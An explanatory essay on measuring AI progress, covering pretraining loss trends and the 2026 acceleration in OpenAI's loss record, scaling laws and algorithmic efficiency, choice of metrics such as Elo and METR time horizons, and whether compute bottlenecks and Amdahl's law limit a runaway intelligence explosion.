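o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Anthropic's models show a smaller gain without a change in loss, as three successive versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 with the same loss of 0.279.

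Epoch AI found that progress also accelerated on three of four broader measures of capability around the time reasoning models arrived. The best score on its own index, one of the three, rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the previous two years. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the gains from reinforcement learning depend more on the type of task than the gains from pretraining do.

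In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress comes from outside pretraining. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and anyone can download open-weight models.) Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

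A developer pays for training once but pays for test-time compute on every question, so if a model thinks ten times as long, each answer costs about ten times as much. Progress that relied only on longer thinking would soon become unaffordable. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of the recent gains come from something else. One check is whether the cost of running the models doubles more slowly than the length of the tasks they can complete. If it does, longer thinking can't be the main explanation.

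### Moving along the curve and shifting it

A lab can lower the loss by spending more compute with the same methods, which moves it along the curve. It can also find methods that reach the same loss with less compute, which shifts the curve itself. We can write both in one formula:

L − E = k × (a × C)^(−0.154),

where k is a constant, C is physical compute and a is the gain from algorithmic progress. The product a × C is *effective compute*. Chinchilla was a shift. It used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the training text, and it performed better.

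*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, so efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Another analysis estimated a factor of about 3, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4.

Ord objected that this progress changes only the constant in the scaling law. If each halving of the reducible loss took 90 times the compute last year, it still does, and only the starting point needs a third as much compute. This is true of a single year, but the constant falls again the next year. Suppose physical compute grows fivefold a year and the cost of a training run grows 3.5-fold, as has happened recently. Without algorithmic progress, halving the reducible loss takes 2.8 years, and the final run costs about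 33 times as much as the first. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the exponent stays the same, but the halving takes 1.7 years and the final run costs 8 times as much as the first.

Some new methods may improve the exponent too. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In an invented example, mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token) cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Effective compute would grow slightly faster than physical compute, which would raise the Chinchilla exponent from 0.154 to about 0.17. Halving the reducible loss would then take about 60 times the compute instead of 90, so returns would still diminish steeply.

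Better training text matters more than better model designs, at least in small experiments. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text had the same effect as 12 times the compute, and the newer recipes the same effect as 3.7 times. Together, that is a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 a year, well below the usual estimate of 3. The leading labs' unpublished methods may explain part of the difference. The small scale may explain more, because 10¹⁹ FLOP is tens of millions of times less than the largest known run, and methods of the type Davidson describes would bring little benefit at that scale.

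By 2026, the most capable models were no longer the ones with the most compute. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A commenter on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* estimated that pretraining GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute still matters a great deal at Anthropic for running experiments, generating training text and reinforcement learning, but the FLOP count of a single run has become a poor guide to a model's capability.

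### The break in 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that loss is the key to understanding progress in AI, and that labs could agree not to go below certain values until they understand and can monitor their models better. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest released model, has a loss of 0.761, and a model still unreleased in November has a loss of 0.732.

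Two days later, the evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the record. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. 机器之心 reports METR's range of uncertainty as roughly 4 to 10 times.

If effective compute grows steadily, a scaling law instead predicts that each year's drop should be smaller than the last, because the same percentage comes off a smaller remainder. Something other than steady growth must explain the break.

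The most mundane explanation for the recent fast drop in loss is that OpenAI caught up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Progress after such a flat period looks steep. From GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.057 a year on average, and the recent rate is 2.7 times that.

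The ordinary law could even account for the whole fall from GPT-4.5 (0.876) to GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761), which took 21 months. Whether it does depends on the lowest possible loss on this code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki lists this unknown floor as a problem with the measure. If Chinchilla's exponent applies, the fall needed about 4 times the effective compute with a floor of 0.3, or about 33 times with a floor of 0.6. At 5 × 3 = 15 times a year, effective compute would grow more than 100 times in 21 months. The fall is therefore compatible with the ordinary law, though this doesn't prove that gw is right.

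Measurement problems could also distort the record. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Ord suspected the shape of the graph was an artefact, though the blog's author doubted it. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledged its test set was small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method uses 10% fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model will have an 11% higher loss per token, which could hide a real improvement. Because the test consists of code, a model trained on more code may also do better on it without predicting other text any better.

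Anthropic's record, which Kaplan published in reply, gives some independent evidence. Its losses are on a different scale from OpenAI's, so only the trends are comparable. According to 机器之心, the loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year up to April and by about 0.043 a year afterwards, roughly twice as fast. This probably overstates the change, since an unreleased model enters the record sooner after its training than a released one. The sevenfold acceleration seems specific to OpenAI.

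Measured capability has also accelerated, but by less than OpenAI's loss. The record score on Epoch AI's index rose from 147 (o3) in April 2025 to 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) in March 2026, or about 13 points a year, close to the long-run trend of 14. At 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 168 in early November. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, about five months ahead of that pace.

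One record above the trend could be a lucky release or the start of a faster trend. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggested that the speed-up might be limited because each lab roughly doubled its pace once, when large-scale reinforcement learning started to work for it. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and Anthropic then overtook OpenAI. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help write its code. If they are right, the pace could continue to rise as the agents improve.

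### Predictions of a scaling wall

In late 2024, news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing disappointing gains, and some commentators concluded that AI would soon stop improving much. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, seemed to support them because smaller reasoning models could beat it despite its size. The reports had a real basis, because OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved until 2026.

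The conclusion was wrong, because capability kept rising throughout the flat period, mainly through reinforcement learning and longer thinking, and then pretraining started to improve again too. Raschka had argued in 2025 that pretraining was not reaching a plateau, and he took the new figures as confirmation. A flat stretch reveals little about the limit, since a model close to its floor and a lab with engineering problems would have produced the same graph between 2023 and 2025. A deliberate delay could also cause a future flat stretch. Anthropic announced at the end of November that it would delay its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

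The 2026 data don't refute diminishing returns either. OpenAI and Anthropic plotted loss against dates, and Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside the labs can tell whether the newest models got more out of each unit of compute or used much more of it. The scaling laws predict that loss will keep falling toward a floor, with each further step requiring more compute.

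To estimate the computing power used to train GPT-4.5, the commenter assumed that 100,000 chips ran for three months, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. If an hour on one chip costs $2, that run cost roughly $420 million. At the same rate, the largest known run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have cost about $700 million, and a Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost less than $140 million. These figures leave out salaries, experiments and failed runs.

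If compute grows fivefold a year, the next tenfold increase will take about 17 months. With costs rising 3.5-fold a year, the price of a training run would go from $700 million to about $4 billion over that time. Without better algorithms, the extra compute would remove 30% of the reducible loss. Ord explained that labs might still accept this because a model's financial value may rise much faster than its accuracy. A system able to do a large share of human work would be worth far more than any training run so far has cost.

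## How the choice of measure changes the picture

The best chess programs steadily gained about 50 Elo points a year, which also raised their odds of beating any fixed opponent by about a third every year. Measured in odds, their growth was exponential. If the shape of the curve depends on the units, the logarithmic returns in chess may only reflect the choice of Elo as the measure.

### Elo and ExpElo

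Readers raised this objection to Ed Felten's chess graph in 2018. In reply, Felten described a second rating in his CITP series, which he called ExpElo. It is the exponential of Elo, and we can write it as

strength = 10^(R/400),

where R is the Elo rating. ExpElo predicts results from the ratio of two strengths instead of the difference between two ratings. A player rated 2,800 is ten times as strong on this scale as one rated 2,400 and should take 10 of every 11 points, or 91%, just as under Elo. The two scales always give the same predictions, so no set of games can show that one of them is right and the other wrong.

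Felten pointed out that the same trick works on any measure. Exponentiating a score that rises linearly makes it rise exponentially, and taking the logarithm of a score that rises exponentially makes it rise linearly.

The trick also changes the apparent returns to compute. In the historical chess records, each tenfold increase in compute came with about 242 Elo points, which multiplies strength by four on the ExpElo scale. Returns still diminish, because a hundred times the compute makes a program only 16 times as strong. But this depends on the number 400 in the formula. If it were 242, strength would be proportional to compute, and if it were 121, strength would grow with the square of compute. Without a reason to prefer a particular scale, anyone with a logarithmic record can therefore get diminishing, proportional or increasing returns by changing one constant.

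Felten thought there was such a reason in chess. Arpad Elo designed his system long before the debate about AI, and chess officials adopted it. The US Chess Federation also sorts players into classes such as expert and master, each 200 Elo points wide. This is fair evidence that chess players think of equal Elo gaps as equal steps in skill, but weaker evidence about intelligence, which the classes were not designed to measure.

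ExpElo also has a natural meaning, because doubling a player's ExpElo doubles their odds against every opponent. But Lewis points out a problem with treating odds as skill in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026). The best chess programs would never lose to a person, so by this measure they are infinitely better than any human. They avoid losing largely by never making a clear mistake, which is only one part of playing chess well.

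Sami Liedes, a reader of Felten's post, rejected both scales. Liedes argued that we can only rank players from worst to best, and that any numbers we attach to them are arbitrary, so the growth rate of those numbers is not evidence of a general trend. Felten accepted that this was arguably right for chess, but replied that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images that a recognition system gets wrong.

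Error rates have the same problem, though. If a system's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%, its accuracy rises by 9 percentage points and then by only 0.9, but its errors become ten times rarer each time. Another reader asked whether a student who scores 75% on a maths test is 50% better at maths than one who scores 50%.

Some findings, such as how much compute one system needs to match another, hold on any scale that keeps the players in the same order. Stockfish 13 could equal the old program Rebel while examining 800 times fewer positions, whether strength is measured in Elo, in ExpElo or without ratings. Felten noted that perfect play also sets an upper limit on both of his scales. Liedes's objection therefore applies to claims about the size of an improvement, but not to claims about the compute needed to reach a given level.

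### Scores with and without a maximum

Percentage scores stop at 100, but some other measures of AI have no upper limit. One is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each stretch. Once the agent almost never fails, a better one is worth little more to this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with an acceptable risk of failure. This engineer keeps benefiting from better agents because there is always a longer task to hand over.

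The paper then compares a leading developer, whose spending on compute keeps growing, with a developer on a fixed budget that still benefits from cheaper chips and better algorithms. It assumes that the leader's time horizon was one hour in early 2025 and doubles every seven months. The other developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas.

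| Years after GPT-4's release | Leader's time horizon | Fixed-budget time horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

After ten years, the leader's horizon is more than 200 times as long, but the two developers' models are almost equally good at one-hour tasks. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how one trend can support opposite conclusions. Someone who looks at success rates will think the extra spending has almost stopped helping, while someone who looks at time horizons will see a growing lead.

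*Two AI Metrics Diverged* proves that the gap always closes in the long run if the score has a maximum. Without a maximum, it normally closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm grows so slowly that going from 10²⁶ to 10⁵² FLOP would raise it by only 0.7. A score with ordinary logarithmic returns grows much faster, so the leader's advantage would keep increasing.

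### Small errors over many steps

A long task can turn a tiny improvement in accuracy into a large improvement in results. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The model finishes with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to a target success rate s gives

n = ln s / ln p.

At 99% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps, and raising accuracy to 99.9% increases that to about 693.

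| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change its score on a test of single steps, but it makes the tasks it can complete about ten times as long. When accuracy is high, the number of steps a model can complete is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles that number. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to slow while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially.

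The word "illusion" is too strong if the question is about compute. Under the Chinchilla law, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* argues that the error rate should fall roughly in proportion to that loss. If so, doubling the length of task a model can complete also takes about 90 times the compute, and ten times the compute allows tasks only about 1.4 times as long. Returns to compute would then diminish steeply even when measured by task length, which has no maximum.

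Task length could still grow exponentially over time, because compute grows exponentially. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as recent trends suggest, this calculation implies that task length doubles about every 20 months. Actual time horizons have doubled several times faster. Better text prediction therefore can't fully explain the growth, and reinforcement learning and longer thinking probably account for much of the difference.

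### An experiment with very long sums

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they can't work out what to do or because they make mistakes while doing it. They designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the researchers give it a word from the list, and it must look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

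Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of making no mistakes by the fifteenth. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even though nearly all of them found a single addition easy. The gains from size did not seem to diminish, but the researchers tested at most four sizes from any one model family and did not try to fit a scaling law.

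If accuracy were constant, a model with an even chance of completing 15 turns without an error would be right on about 95% of turns. The models started out much more accurate than that and got worse. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of each model's earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they too did worse when it was full of mistakes.

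Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the earlier answers looked like. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The researchers measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tried managed more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Using the extra compute to collect many separate answers and take a majority vote helped much less.

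These models are more than a year old, and the task is artificial, since a few lines of ordinary code could add the numbers without mistakes. The experiment is most useful as a test of the formula. It confirms that small differences in reliability become large differences in the length of task a model can complete, but it shows that the chance of an error can change during a task.

Real work breaks the formula's assumptions in other ways. Many mistakes are recoverable, as when a programmer runs the code, sees it fail and fixes it. If a model makes errors in 1% of steps but finds and repairs 90% of them, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the length of task it has an even chance of completing rises from 69 steps to 693. Better checking can therefore help as much as a tenfold cut in the error rate. But some tasks contain a step that the model can't do at all, and it will fail those tasks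 however reliable it is at everything else.

If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time would always be 3.1 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on time horizons, found a ratio of about 5 on real software tasks. The success rate therefore falls more gradually with task length than the formula predicts, as we would expect if tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty.

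### METR's time horizons

To measure a model's time horizon, METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks and uses those times as the tasks' lengths. It then has the model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of 27 hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes skilled people 27 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

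METR's first paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Measured in hours of human work, AI capability that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so its returns look better than proportional on this measure. The returns look logarithmic on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by a roughly steady number of points each year. Neither comparison isolates the effect of compute, because better methods and longer thinking also raised both measures.

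Lewis argues that the steep curve of time horizons and the straight line of test scores show essentially the same progress. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 6 more percentage points of success. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. By Lewis's conversion, that is a gain of about 8 percentage points in success rate. If capability were instead proportional to the horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

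METR measured how long the tasks take people, so the exponential growth in horizons isn't just an artifact of the arithmetic. Lewis accepts this but suggests that the growth is exponential because people need exponentially more time as a task gets harder for them. The length of a task also depends on who does it. On some maintenance tasks on METR's own software, METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had recruited to set the human times.

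Doubling the time horizon may also be harder at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon could rise quickly from 3 to 30 minutes even if its underlying ability were improving no faster than before.

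The estimates also change with the choice of tasks and statistical methods. When METR updated its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so it doesn't indicate a further acceleration. Correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The choice of tasks and methods matters more as fewer tasks remain that models can't do.

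A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not report horizons at 99% success because that would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It also describes METR's tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, which often involves other people and has no automatic test of success. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when it was checked automatically.

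METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's staff considered useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI similarly warns that the acceleration it found in its own measures was mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning therefore works well.

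Data from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between tests and daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that OpenAI and Google published for their internal work with horizons that others extrapolated from Epoch AI's index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These extrapolations were not METR's own measurements. If the gap stayed constant, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of only 18 months, at one doubling every 3.6 months. More importantly, Naam claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

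### From scores to economic value

The most useful measure depends on the decision someone has to make. A company that wants a model for one fixed job should look at the success rate on that job. If it wants to leave an agent unsupervised, it needs a time horizon measured on work like its own, at a reliability much higher than 50%. A researcher studying returns to compute can avoid the problem of scale by comparing how much compute different systems need to reach the same level of performance.

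None of these measures directly gives the value of an improvement. Suppose a company earns $100 each time a model completes a task and loses $300 each time it fails. The model breaks even at 75% success, so years of steady progress below that level might earn the company nothing. The average profit per task is $20 at 80% success, $60 at 90% and $96 at 99%. Improving from 75% to 80% therefore makes the product profitable, while improving from 90% to 99% raises the profit by 60%.

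Competition can make small differences even more valuable. Lewis compares this with football, where the best players may earn many times as much as ordinary professionals without running ten times faster. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. A model with a tiny lead wins the whole contract, even when all the models are close to the maximum score.

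Sinha and colleagues suggest that the length of task a model can complete, called its horizon, may be a better guide to its value than accuracy is, because employers often pay people for their time. So far, horizon and value have been only loosely related. As horizons grew from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Lewis adds that AI agents have since changed the way many programmers work, yet the horizon curve shows no corresponding jump. An earlier model may already have been good enough, and people may have needed time to build products around it and learn to use them.

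Lewis considers economic results the least bad measure of AI progress because they are closest to what people care about. But they are hard to interpret. AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, but any effect on overall employment is still difficult to see. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and the number of customers, so it can rise quickly even if the models improve slowly.

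*Two AI Metrics Diverged* calls for more research on how revenue rises with spending on compute, which is the key question for returns to compute. It cites a 2025 estimate that OpenAI's revenue was growing about threefold a year. The cost of training a leading model has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. If both trends held, revenue per dollar spent on the largest training run would fall by about 14% a year, a much gentler decline than the scaling laws show for loss.

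## Why faster hardware does not speed up everything

Computers became faster over the decades because people kept working out how to improve them. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory, considered what would happen once computers did this work themselves. Hutter quotes a short version of the argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his warnings about AI, gave in 1996.

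The argument assumes that computing speed doubles every two years. Once AI systems are as good as human researchers, they take over the research, and two years later their computers are twice as fast. The AI systems then think twice as fast too, so they do the next two years' worth of research in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. These times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so computing speed would become infinite four years after AI reached the human level, which gives a timescale for Good's intelligence explosion. Hutter remarked that if the argument is valid, Moore's law predicts its own breakdown, through enormous acceleration instead of the slowdown most people expect.

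The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling takes 50% more research than the last, each wait is three quarters as long as the previous one, and the waits add up to eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much, the wait stays at two years forever. The argument also assumes that research consists entirely of thinking, so that nobody has to wait for a factory or an experiment, and that physics sets no limit on how fast computers can get.

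### Physical limits to computing

Hutter thought the laws of physics would probably rule out infinite speed. One physical constraint is Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit of information, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit floating-point operation, or roughly 250 million times as much. A single operation erases many bits, so the real gap is smaller. If it erases a thousand, such a chip could become about 250,000 times more efficient before it reached the limit. Designs that avoid erasing bits could in principle go further.

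A 250,000-fold improvement is about 18 doublings. These would take 36 years at one doubling every two years, but just under four years in Solomonoff's argument. This limit would therefore stop the runaway only after computers had become vastly faster. Hutter made the same point without figures, arguing that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would still change the world beyond recognition.

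After that, computing power could grow only by using more matter. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. Hutter added that engineering difficulties may well stop this growth long before physical limits do.

### Amdahl's law

If part of a job gets faster and the rest does not, the slow part limits the gain. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share p of the job runs s times faster, then

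overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose faster hardware runs 90% of a 100-hour job 100 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 hours remain, so the job takes 10.9 hours and runs about 9 times faster. Even if the 90 hours shrank to nothing, the job would take 10 hours, so it can never run more than 10 times faster.

| Share of the job that speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share runs 10 times faster | If it runs 100 times faster | Limit |
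|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

We can apply this to the speed-doubling argument, in which the first doubling takes two years. Suppose 18 months of that go to thinking and six to making the new chips. The second doubling then takes 15 months, because the thinking shrinks to nine months but the manufacturing still takes six. The third takes 10.5 months, and later ones approach six months. Ten doublings take about eight years, compared with 20 years at the original pace and just under four if everything speeds up.

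Growth would then be fast and exponential instead of runaway. This would still be a very large change, with precedents in economic history. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution.

### The slow parts of AI research

Manufacturing a finished chip design takes months, and building a new factory takes years. A large training run takes weeks or months. Faster chips could shorten the run, but labs have mostly used them to train larger models instead. Faster thinking on the same chips wouldn't shorten the run.

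Research outside computing depends even more on physical work. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, researchers at Google DeepMind expect AI scientists to run short of physical resources and real-world tests before promising ideas. They propose a market that would match ideas with scarce laboratory equipment. AI can already do some laboratory work. Clark reports that Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45% of the 92 tasks in SciUniverse, a test of how well models operate a mostly automated laboratory. This can save technicians time, but it does not make cells in a dish grow faster.

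In May 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. If AI research consisted only of programming and Claude's share took no time, research would run five times faster. The measured speedup was much smaller. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that a METR study commissioned by Anthropic found that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help with programming, which means that this help alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

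By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 1.8 means that the work AI made faster had previously taken up at least 44% of the time, so up to 56% of the job may not have become any faster. This calculation is rough because it treats progress in scores as proportional to the speed of research, and METR described its estimate as very uncertain. Outsiders can't fully check that estimate because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

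*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that AI use per researcher at OpenAI, measured in tokens, rose to 124 times its earlier level, while each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. These figures fit the idea that something other than thinking, most obviously the supply of compute, limits the number of experiments. But some of the extra tokens may have gone into planning better experiments, and a count of experiments doesn't show how useful they were.

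### Compute and research labour

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but people can reorganise their work around the slow part. A lab with plenty of researchers and little compute might spend longer choosing each experiment, or test ideas on small models first. A central question in the debate about runaway AI progress is how far people can work around such bottlenecks.

Economists treat research labour (the thinking) and compute for experiments as two inputs to research. The inputs are *substitutes* if more of one can easily make up for less of the other, and *complements* if each is of little use without the other. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements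 if it is below 1.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used a standard formula for combining the two:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

F is the total research effort, K is research compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows what happens to F if compute stays at 1 unit while labour grows, for example because a lab runs many AI researchers. Both inputs have equal weight, and F starts at 1. (At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.)

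| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with labour in place of the speed of the faster part. Whenever σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much extra labour can help. A runaway on a fixed stock of chips would then require each improvement in algorithms to make the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because it would mean human researchers alone could set off a runaway. If σ is above 1, whether a runaway happens depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find, which researchers summarise as r, the returns to research.

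Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, one per company per year. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. This gave σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Each time wages doubled relative to the price of compute, labs would use about six times as much compute per employee.

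Their second estimate used the number of large experiments as the input instead of raw compute. Researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the best current ones, and these tests get more expensive as the models grow. The result was σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding large experiments achieves nothing.

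The estimates differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If one FLOP costs a tenth as much as before but the leading model needs 1,000 times as many, a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. Measured in FLOP, compute was getting cheaper, and buyers shift spending towards a cheaper input when it can substitute for others. Measured in large experiments, it was getting more expensive, and buyers spend a larger share on a more expensive input when nothing else can replace it.

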